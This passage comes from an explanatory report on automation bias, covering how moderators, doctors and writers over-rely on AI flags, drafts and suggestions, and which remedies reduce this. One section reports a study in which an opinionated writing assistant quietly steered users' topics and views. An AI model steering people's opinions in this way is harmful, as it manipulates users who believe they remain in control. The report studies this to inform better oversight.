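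Training may explain the difference. Snapchat's moderators apply the same policy every day, so they can notice when an explanation doesn't fit it. Most people don't know German criminal law that well, so a confident recommendation may be the best guide they have. Inexperienced radiologists were also worse than experienced ones at rejecting wrong suggestions.

A clear rule probably helps too. A moderator can ask whether a post attacks a protected group, and the answer may settle the matter whatever the AI suggested. Wang's respondents had a definition of hate speech, but they still had to rate how hateful a tweet was on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone persuaded by an argument can change her rating from 3 to 4 without denying anything she noticed in the tweet.

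The form of the help may matter as much as who receives it. A tag only marks a phrase, so the reader still has to decide what it means in context, whereas a fluent paragraph also supplies an interpretation. Readers tend to look for evidence that supports an answer they have just read. Carvallo's participants were also crowdworkers, yet random highlights barely reduced their accuracy, so inexperience alone doesn't make people follow whatever an AI shows them.

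The moderators at Snapchat also had hundreds of chances to discover that the explanations were sometimes wrong. Wang's respondents apparently saw one tweet each, so they could not learn how much to trust GPT-3.

None of the experiments varied these things separately. To find out which matters most, researchers could show both groups the same posts with the same wrong verdicts, but give professional moderators persuasive paragraphs and crowdworkers tags. Until someone does, a company would be taking a risk by assuming that its moderators will resist a chatbot's arguments because Snapchat's moderators resisted wrong tags.

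### When people disagree about what is hateful

Calling a flag wrong assumes that the post has a correct label. Tonneau's annotators had training and a written policy, but they agreed only moderately about whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral. They scored 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Calabrese and colleagues cite research in which people who were not professional moderators changed their minds about the same post over time, with no new information.

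Calabrese and colleagues judge reviewers' decisions against the platform's policy. A platform has to make a single decision about each post, so a reviewer is wrong if her decision goes against the policy, whatever she personally thinks. This lets the researchers count errors, but it doesn't make the policy fair. If a company banned every use of a slur, a reviewer who removed a post quoting the slur to condemn it would be counted as correct.

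If hatefulness is partly a matter of judgement, someone who changes her rating after reading an explanation hasn't necessarily made a mistake. She may have learned from it what a coded phrase means. By Wang and colleagues' measure, her change would count as a misclassification if it changed the majority verdict, even though the new verdict was better informed.

Researchers can test for automation bias without knowing the right label. They could attach flags to borderline posts at random and check whether reviewers remove more of the flagged ones. Random flags carry no information about the posts, so any difference would show that reviewers were giving the flags undue weight. Researchers would need to measure each reviewer's decisions rather than her accuracy, which could stay the same if the flags led her to remove some posts correctly and others wrongly.

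The bias is probably strongest on borderline posts, because a reviewer with no firm view of her own has little reason to disagree with the AI's flag. It is also hardest to notice on these posts, since either decision looks defensible afterwards.

The problem is even harder to notice if the company uses its reviewers' decisions to check the classifier. Calabrese and colleagues point out that platforms treat professional moderators' decisions as the correct answers. In the invented example, only 29% of flags were correct. If reviewers accept all the correct flags and 40% of the wrong ones, the company will record 57% as correct, and the classifier will look even more accurate if reviewers defer to it more often.

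### Human review of complaints

The Digital Services Act gives users a way to challenge these decisions. Under Article 20, online platforms must have a system for handling complaints. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which can't be made by automated means alone. This rule covers only complaints, so a platform may still remove a post automatically.

The requirement ensures that a person is involved, but not that she judges the post independently. She may see both the classifier's flag and a colleague's decision to accept it, and take these as two reasons to think the post is hateful. But if the colleague simply followed the flag, that decision adds no new evidence.

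The author of a post can use a complaint to tell the second reviewer something the first didn't know, such as that he was quoting a slur to condemn it. She then knows what to look for when she reads the post. This helps only if the author complains, and an employer who allows four seconds for each complaint will get little benefit from it.

People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the system can correct some omissions, but not those that nobody reports. As Sekwenz and colleagues note, the Act places no general duty on platforms to monitor what users post, so a hateful post that the classifier misses may never reach a person who can remove it.

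## Drafting responses: what writers correct and what they leave in

Someone who comes across a hateful post can answer it instead of reporting it, and an AI can draft the answer. Some doctors already use similar drafts to reply to patients, and many email apps offer them. A draft is harder to check than a flag, which claims only that a post may break a rule. A draft contains many claims, as well as choices about what to mention, what to leave out and what tone to take.

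Suppose a patient writes to her surgeon a few days after a cataract operation. Her eye is red, and she wants to know when she can swim. An AI drafts a friendly reply saying that some redness is normal and that she can swim after a week. The surgeon would have told her to wait a month. He would also have told her to call the clinic if the redness got worse, which the draft doesn't mention.

The wrong date is a factual error that the surgeon can catch by reading the draft carefully. The missing advice is an omission, which he will notice only if he thinks about what a good reply should contain. A draft can also lead a writer to adopt a view. If this one recommended operating on the other eye soon, the surgeon might give that advice although he had not been considering it, and he might find no false statement to correct.

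Even a very accurate AI will often write drafts that are partly wrong. If a draft contains ten claims, and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, about 18% of drafts will contain at least one error. Throwing away the whole draft would waste good text, so the writer has to find the bad sentence. Rejecting a draft also takes more work than rejecting a flag, which a moderator can do with one click. A doctor who rejects a draft has to write the reply herself.

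*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes two risks of poor drafts. Doctors may have to edit them so heavily that they save no time, or may send the bad parts to patients unedited. The amount of editing alone can't show which drafts are safe, since doctors might leave a draft unchanged either because it is good or because they didn't check it properly.

### Doctors who edited AI drafts

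In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three surgeons answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited a draft by the language model GPT-4o, and one told the model how to change its draft.

| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
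| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

When they could edit the text directly, the surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged. Most of these were probably fine. The surgeons generally found the drafts accurate, and colleagues who didn't know how each answer was written rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the handwritten ones. But the raters could perhaps guess from the length which answers were AI-assisted, and surgeons may write more to a real patient than they did for a study.

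The surgeons did catch some obvious mistakes. The model answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation. One surgeon changed the answer to yes, and another told the model to remove the sentence. A third noticed that the model's advice to fast for six hours was wrong for surgery under local anaesthetic.

They were less strict about advice they merely disagreed with. One surgeon left in a draft's advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". Leaving it in may not have been an error, since surgeons differ on such things and a hospital may prefer them all to give the same answer. The draft may have been just as good if the second week was only his habit, but if he had a good medical reason for it, he gave the draft too much weight.

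The surgeons probably read most of the drafts. The ones they edited took about 50 seconds each, so the unchanged ones took about 21 seconds on average, enough to read some 60 words once. Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer from scratch, so surgeons saved time only when they left the draft unchanged.

Editing may be even slower in ordinary practice. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care doctors concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The researchers used a tool that compares AI replies with real ones, which is less direct evidence about time than watching doctors at work.

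Sharma and colleagues did not plant mistakes in the drafts, so their study doesn't measure the share of errors that surgeons missed. They cite earlier work, including Biro and colleagues' 2025 paper on primary-care messages, to support the concern that doctors rely on drafts instead of using their own judgement.

There is also evidence that doctors can catch details an AI has invented when checking is their main job. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary-care doctors reviewed notes and patient messages that an AI system had written after simulated consultations. They accepted its messages, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. A qualitative evaluation found that they consistently corrected invented details, which were about as common in the work of human clinicians doing the same task. They saw no clinically significant reason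 to edit 55% of the AI's messages, compared with 58.3% of those by other primary-care doctors, so they seem to have been about as strict with the AI as with other doctors.

### Most drafts go unused

In real hospitals, doctors and nurses seem to ignore most AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of use between 12% and 20% in several live trials. In one, by Afshar and colleagues (2024), the rate rose to about 36% at follow-up. Staff in that trial used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, whereas the surgeons in India left unchanged 76% of the drafts they could edit directly.

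The surgeons answered general questions that any cataract patient might ask, while the hospital staff answered real messages about particular patients, whose records might contain something that made the standard answer wrong. The staff could also ignore a draft and write their own reply, so the drafts they used were probably better than average.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many drafts may have gone unused because no reply was needed, rather than because staff carefully read and rejected them.

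The drafts that staff do use can contain serious errors. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Shan Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The danger to patients depends on how many of these drafts doctors would send, and a low rate of use is little reassurance if the dangerous drafts look as good as the others.

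### Emails made entirely of suggestions

People often send AI-written emails without changing them. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested an app in which users tap a sentence in an email and choose from suggested replies to it. In a preliminary study, 17 people answered two simulated emails a day for five days. They composed 30% of their replies entirely from suggestions, without editing them.

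This figure isn't a rate of over-reliance, because it doesn't separate good suggestions from bad ones. The emails were also invented, so a participant who accepted a lunch invitation might have had no real plans that made this the wrong answer.

A count of edits also leaves out some of the participants' choices. For each sentence, the app offered two positive, two negative and two neutral replies. Someone who picked "no" made the most important decision herself, even if she typed nothing. Accepting a single complete draft involves less choice, because the draft already contains the yes or no.

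To measure over-reliance, researchers need to give people relevant facts that the AI lacks. Zindulka and colleagues did this in their main experiment, with 126 people. Before each reply, participants read a short briefing that the AI did not see. For example, it might say they were busy on the date of a school reunion. The AI could then suggest a reply that contradicted the briefing, and anyone who sent that reply would be making a clear mistake. Participants had an incentive to accept, since they took 2.0 minutes on average when the AI could generate a whole reply and 3.2 minutes when they wrote by hand.

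### Noticing what is missing

Even a careful reader can miss an omission because there is no text to object to. If doctors judge a draft by what is on the page, they will probably reject drafts with obvious flaws, such as a wrong date, and let through more drafts with omissions, such as a missing warning.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's hospitals. Clinicians had used 132 of them. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Discarded drafts more often had conspicuous faults, such as the wrong patient's name. Some subtler errors, including failures to direct a patient to more urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts they used.

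The overall difference is large and suggests that clinicians picked better drafts, but the evidence on omissions is much weaker. Failures to direct patients to urgent care were only 1.1 percentage points more frequent in the used drafts, which amounts to one or two errors at most, given 36 errors in 132 drafts. The checker was also unreliable, assigning exactly the same error labels as a doctor to only half of the 100 messages the doctor reviewed. And because it examined only the drafts, clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending their replies.

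People's edits fit the idea that omissions are easy to overlook, but they don't prove it. Across the two editing methods, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail and 43 additions. On the first screen of Zindulka's preliminary app, people removed text 25 times and added information 11 times. But AI drafts tend to be long, so editors may have had more to remove than to add.

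A draft can also prevent omissions. One of the surgeons worried that she was forgetting something when she wrote from scratch, and answers written that way were rated less complete. The aid in the 1999 flight simulator improved students' overall performance but made them miss events it didn't announce. A doctor with a draft might likewise forget fewer things in total but become less likely to think of whatever the AI left out.

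To test whether a draft causes doctors to omit information, researchers could remove one important warning from it and compare how often doctors include the warning when editing the draft and when writing from scratch. If most doctors writing from scratch include the warning and most of those editing the draft don't, the draft has caused the omission.

### Adopting a point of view

In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant, instructed to favour one side, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment and another as evidence that opinionated assistants change both what people write and the views they hold afterwards, often without their noticing. To find out how this happens, they analysed 1,291 writing sessions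 from the 2023 experiment and interviewed 19 other people who had just done a similar task.

In the interviews, people watched a replay of their own session and explained what they had been thinking. Many had begun with their own ideas, but when a suggestion appeared, they read it and asked themselves whether they agreed with it rather than what they thought about social media. They kept suggestions because they agreed with them, admired the wording, found accepting them easier than writing, or saw them as a default they could change later.

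Writers often accepted a suggestion if they saw nothing wrong with it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The surgeon who left in the advice about washing one's hair applied much the same standard.

A writer who checks each of an AI assistant's suggestions can still end up with a biased text, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose she would agree with five points in favour of social media and five against it. If the assistant suggests only the five against, she may write a completely one-sided essay, although she has checked each point and agrees with it. To notice the problem, she would have to think of the five points that the assistant never suggested.

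Editing may not remove the bias. People changed "however" to "but", shortened sentences and added examples from their own lives, while often keeping the central idea. One man deleted "overall" from the claim that social media was, overall, good for society, because he wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. His version was more cautious but still based on the assistant's claim, so counting edits would make him seem more independent than he was.

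The participants felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One denied that the AI had influenced him, since he had turned down some of its suggestions. Two others said that after a few sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end, much as people check a system less after a run of correct outputs.

Rejecting a suggestion did not always remove its influence. Some people who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so they still discussed topics it had introduced. Telling writers that an assistant is biased might therefore stop them from adopting its opinion but still leave it some influence over what they write about.

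The writing sessions show a similar effect on a larger scale. Compared with people writing without AI, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics. The link between suggestions and topics remained after the researchers accounted for text that people had copied directly.

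Part of that link could arise because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written. Someone who began by writing about bullying would probably get more suggestions about bullying. The differences between the groups are better evidence of influence, since the experiment determined which assistant each person had.

People who wrote with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Its suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimate that suggestions would have appeared for 72 seconds during the pauses of people writing alone, so those with the assistant probably spent at least 37 seconds evaluating its text. They therefore had not accepted everything blindly, but the assistant still influenced them.

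Changing one's mind after reading a good argument isn't automation bias, but people who see arguments from only one side should allow for the ones they haven't seen. Many of these writers apparently didn't realise that the selection was biased. The researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided, which made the effect easier to see. An ordinary writing assistant with a weaker slant may well have a smaller effect, though it could influence the same person every day.

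### Replying to hate speech

Mun and colleagues (2024), cited in Schmidt and Koch's *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), found that people want help with wording counterspeech, managing their emotions and finding facts. People also worry that AI would make the replies less authentic and leave them less in control, and about who would be responsible for the result.

Schmidt and Koch built a browser tool meant to address these worries. Users have to enter their own idea before the AI writes anything. They also say whether they belong to the group under attack and choose a style and length. The tool then offers three replies, which they can edit and copy.

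Ten people tested it. Each picked three of eight hateful comments and answered them without help, then answered the same three with the tool. About a week later, they rated one another's replies from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.11 | 3.98 |
| Lack of toxicity | 3.87 | 4.20 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.28 |
| Specificity | 3.69 | 3.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.29 | 3.60 |

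The replies written with the tool scored higher on every quality, but this doesn't show that the tool improved them. Everyone used the tool second, after thinking about the same comments, so their replies might have improved anyway. A group that wrote twice without the tool would have shown how much practice helped. The raters also agreed very little with one another. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

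With the tool, the average time per reply rose from 2.5 to 3.9 minutes, and nine of the ten people took longer even though they had practised. They may have spent the extra time comparing the suggestions, editing them or learning the interface. The slowdown could be a good thing if they spent the time thinking about what to say.

The more empathetic replies may not have reflected the participants' own views. Schmidt and Koch had instructed the model to write empathetically and to prioritize its default guidelines over the user's input. Several participants found the results generic, and one objected to a stock phrase about understanding where the other person was coming from, because she didn't understand. Some people in the targeted group felt that empathy towards the hateful writer was false or dismissive of their own experience. Others were glad of a calmer reply than they would have written.

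Participants in the interviews felt responsible for replies based on their own ideas, even though they hadn't written every sentence. They may have had real control, since the tool required their input and gave them three replies to choose from. But the writers in Bhat's interviews also felt in control while the assistant was steering their choice of topics, so these feelings are weak evidence that a reply says what its author would otherwise have said.

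Schmidt and Koch did not log people's edits or count factual errors in the replies, so their study can't show how many mistakes people left in. They describe several earlier tools for writing counterspeech but mention no measurement of uncorrected errors for any of them. Someone answering a false claim about migrants and crime may be slow to doubt a statistic the AI invented, because it supports her side, and the person she is answering can use the mistake to discredit her. Researchers could measure how often writers leave in such errors by planting a false statistic in some suggestions and counting how often it remains in the final replies.

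## What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost

To judge a remedy for over-reliance, we need to know how many more wrong outputs people catch and how many more right outputs they reject. For example, a hospital could tell its doctors to place less trust in AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors would probably send fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they would also rewrite more replies that were fine.

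When an AI is usually right, people who indiscriminately reject more of its outputs lose more right answers than they gain. A good remedy has to help people tell which outputs are wrong, so that they become more suspicious of those in particular.

Researchers often measure automation bias only by how often people agree with wrong recommendations. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants and found that this was the most common measure. By this measure, lowering people's trust in all recommendations looks like an improvement, even if they also reject more correct ones.

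### Warnings and accuracy figures

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They had previously found that people who use a biased AI keep making its mistakes after they stop using it, so they also tested whether a warning prevents that.

Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. An AI labelled 60 samples as positive or negative. It got ten wrong, all with the same narrow majority of 60% to 40%. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

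In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The first group misjudged 13% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 20% for the second group and 29% for the group given no figure. All three groups did about equally well on the samples the AI got right, so neither message seems to have made students reject correct recommendations.

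Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the AI's error rate is better than stating its accuracy, but the difference between the students told one and those told the other was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the students told "20% wrong" and those told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The students told nothing later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, so they had noticed that it made mistakes and still followed more of them than the "20% wrong" group did.

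The second experiment, with 198 people, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated it with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misjudged samples, with the second experiment's two versions averaged:

| | Samples the AI got wrong | Equally close samples it got right | The first kind again, after the AI was off |
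|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, warned | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Second experiment, not warned | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Third experiment, warned | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Third experiment, not warned | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Third experiment, no AI at any stage | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning cut errors by almost half, with no visible increase in how often people rejected good advice. In the third, the same warning made hardly any difference while the AI was on. People without the AI misjudged only 4% of the samples it got wrong, so the AI caused most of the errors in both the warned and unwarned groups that used it.

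The warning may do more to stop people from absorbing the bias. In the third experiment, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI once it was off. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, but testing that requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly. The second experiment supports their conclusion better, though even there the warning did not significantly change how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Many people judged those samples in the direction of the AI's bias.

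A warning takes a few seconds to read, so it is worth giving. An employer who relies on it alone is taking a risk, because two very similar experiments produced very different results.

### Explanations

Romeo and Conti found that explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI system without making their decisions more accurate, even though seeing the AI's reasons should help users notice when those reasons are bad. In one of the experiments they reviewed, 92 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions, and some also saw heatmaps marking the areas each suggestion was based on. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the others.

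People may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent without examining its content, and then accept more of the system's outputs, whether right or wrong. Checking an explanation can also take as much work as doing the task, for example when it requires reading the passage that a question is about.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. They tested this by asking 340 people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went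 through a wall.

The highlighted route made no difference on 10 by 10 mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. On 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. An exploratory analysis found that their overall accuracy rose too, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The researchers also expected an improvement on medium-sized mazes but did not find one. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more. A highlighted route is easier to check than a written list of moves such as "left, up, right".

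Mazes suit this remedy unusually well because a wrong route crosses a wall, which anyone can see without training. Many real explanations contain no such visible error. If a classifier wrongly flags a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, and gives "contains a slur" as its reason, the reason is true, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake. A draft reply to a patient could be easier to check if each claim linked to the line in her records that supported it, since a doctor can read one line much faster than a whole file. But the doctor would still have to notice any missing advice without the help of those links.

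### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of it with AI, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

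The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. In one design, people had to choose before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their choice. In another, they had to click a button to see the answer, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while a message showed that the AI was processing the image. In the other designs, people saw the answer and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence, or worked without AI. Each person used two of the designs.

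| | No AI | Answer and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's choice followed when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, and the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. But forcing did not eliminate over-reliance, since people without the AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only decisions in which both the ingredient removed and its replacement were the best available, forcing no longer significantly reduced the share of wrong AI answers that people followed.

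Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to make more mistakes when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. In 100 meals, forcing would gain about five correct choices where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right. If those rates held for other AIs, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. That threshold is very rough, because it depends on a small loss inferred from rounded averages. Still, forcing makes most sense with a mediocre AI, or where the AI's errors do much more harm than the mistakes people make by rejecting its correct advice.

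The evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing is weaker than often assumed. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than designs without forcing. On scales from 1 to 5, they also rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. They may have liked it because it let them think less, or people who trust an AI more may be easier to mislead.

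Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among those with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, the share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient to remove.

Other experiments have compared people who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer with people who see the answer first. Romeo and Conti report that Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people assessing a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI if they saw its assessment before forming their own. When Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tested doctors reading heart traces and scans, showing the AI's answer first improved the doctors' accuracy but also made them more likely to be influenced by wrong answers. Doctors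 who judged first sometimes clung to their own view, and they could come to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them. To choose between the two orders, a hospital would need to know how often its AI is wrong and which mistakes are most important to prevent.

### Stated uncertainty

Reporting an AI's confidence in each output could help people choose which outputs to check, which a general error rate can't do. This works only if the AI reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Suppose two AIs are each right about 90 times in 100. The first reports 90% confidence every time, which is accurate but doesn't help a reviewer choose what to check. The second reports 99% confidence on 80 outputs and 54% on the other 20. If those figures are accurate, about nine of its ten errors are among those 20.

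In the carbohydrate experiment, one of the two simple designs told people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. This design did no better than the explanation without a confidence figure. People may have ignored the figure, or noticed it and still been unable to find a better answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe several promising ways to estimate a language model's confidence. Some use the probabilities the model gives to individual pieces of text, and others compare its repeated answers to the same question. They conclude that reliable estimates are still harder to obtain for language models than for older predictive systems. They also describe interfaces that change with the model's confidence, such as by explaining alternative answers when confidence is low. Such an interface would direct users' attention to the cases most likely to need it, but to the wrong cases if the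 confidence estimates were bad.

### Training with planted errors

An instructor can plant errors in an AI's practice outputs and show trainees which errors they missed. This might work better than a warning, because trainees see what a mistake looks like and learn that they can miss one.

There is little evidence on what reduces over-reliance. Romeo and Conti recommend training that shows people both the strengths and the limits of a system, a proposal they take from Nourani and colleagues (2022). In that team's experiment with 116 people, those who saw the system's weaknesses first relied on it less and made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but they underestimated what it could do. Training that shows mostly failures could therefore reduce over-reliance but lead people to underestimate the system.

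Everyone in the maze experiment had training of this kind. The AI was wrong on one practice maze in five, and people learned immediately whether their own answers were right. They still accepted wrong exits afterwards. Because everyone had the practice, we can't tell whether they would have accepted more without it. A proper test would give two groups the same number of practice cases, plant errors in only one group's cases, and then count how many new errors each group caught and how many correct outputs it rejected.

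Training seems most likely to help when an AI's mistakes follow a pattern. The Deusto AI was wrong about one kind of sample every time, and practice with corrections could have taught people to distrust it only on those samples. Moderators could likewise practise on counterspeech and on posts that quote or reclaim slurs. This would take them away from the queue for an hour or two, and they would have to repeat it whenever the company updates the model and its mistakes change.

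### Accountability and pay for accuracy

Employers can also hold people responsible for errors. Romeo and Conti write that this remedy lacks empirical support, citing an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) in which 93 people chose job candidates with an AI's help. Emphasising their responsibility did not significantly affect how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them about possible errors made them check more. Romeo and Conti's conclusion seems too strong, because their review covers only work published since 2015 and so leaves out the flight simulator experiment, in which students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. A reminder of responsibility is also a weaker incentive than knowing that someone will ask you to justify a decision.

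Pay may reduce over-reliance when it depends directly on accuracy. In one of the later maze experiments, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that over-reliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* had much less to gain from each extra check, because only the most accurate tenth received a bonus.

However, if a company disciplines moderators for accepting wrong flags but not for rejecting right ones, moderators can protect themselves by rejecting more flags, right or wrong. Scoring both kinds of error takes time, because someone has to produce reliable answers to compare the moderators' decisions with.

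### Checking everything or a chosen sample

Even a short delay adds up over thousands of posts. In the invented platform with 13,950 flagged posts, moderators who took 18 seconds a post needed 70 hours. A 30-second wait before each flag would raise that to at least 116 hours, even if they read the post during the wait and decided as soon as it ended. Making them decide before they see the AI's recommendation adds less delay, but it gives up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

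If the hours are fixed, careful checking of some outputs means not checking others. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer has five hours. She can spend 18 seconds on each output, or 90 seconds on each of 200. Assume that a quick look catches 30% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of right outputs, while a careful look catches 80% and wrongly rejects 1%. Assume also that 30 of the 50 errors are among the 200 outputs about which the AI is least confident:

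| How she spends five hours | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Right outputs rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look at everything | 15 | 19 |
| Careful look at 200 chosen at random | 8 | 2 |
| Careful look at the 200 least confident | 24 | 2 |

With these invented rates, a quick look at every output does more harm than good, although it would let the company claim that a human had reviewed every decision. Careful checks of a random sample miss most errors. Careful checks work best when she can find the outputs most likely to be wrong.

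Where confidence scores are poor, a company could choose which outputs to review by the type of case, or by what its reviewers know and the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who continued past a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The extra questioning did not necessarily hurt, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The researchers suggest that participants succeeded partly because they answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve, because people will know fewer things that the models don't.

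Targeted checks miss errors that the AI makes confidently on cases that look ordinary. The company therefore also needs to check a small random sample, which will catch few errors but will show how many the targeted checks miss. Some kinds of output need to be checked every time. For example, a doctor can't send four in five replies to patients without reading them just because the AI seemed sure.

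### Planted test cases

A company can measure its reviewers' over-reliance by planting test cases in their normal work. It takes posts whose correct treatment experts have already agreed on, attaches a wrong AI label to some and a right one to others, and mixes them into the queue. To judge any remedy, it needs to know the share of wrong labels that reviewers accept and the share of right labels they reject. To test for omission errors, it can plant hateful posts among the unflagged posts that reviewers check.

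Other reviewers should judge the same posts without labels, to show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

Small tests are imprecise. If reviewers accepted 15 of 50 wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval for their true acceptance rate would run from about 19% to 44%. A company could use a result like that to notice a serious problem in a team, but ranking individual moderators by it would be unfair. Testing 2% of the 13,950 flagged posts would take 279 cases and about an hour and a half of reviewers' time, plus the experts' time to settle the answers.

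The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are as obvious as a "hate speech" label on a recipe, reviewers will easily reject them and the company will conclude that the reviewers are vigilant. Errors found through complaints make better tests, though they leave out mistakes that nobody complained about. The company must also make sure that decisions on test cases have no effect, especially if the test case is a draft with dangerous advice for a patient.

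### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

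These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later date covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Content moderation is not on the list, so Article 14 would not apply to a moderator's decisions even after these dates.

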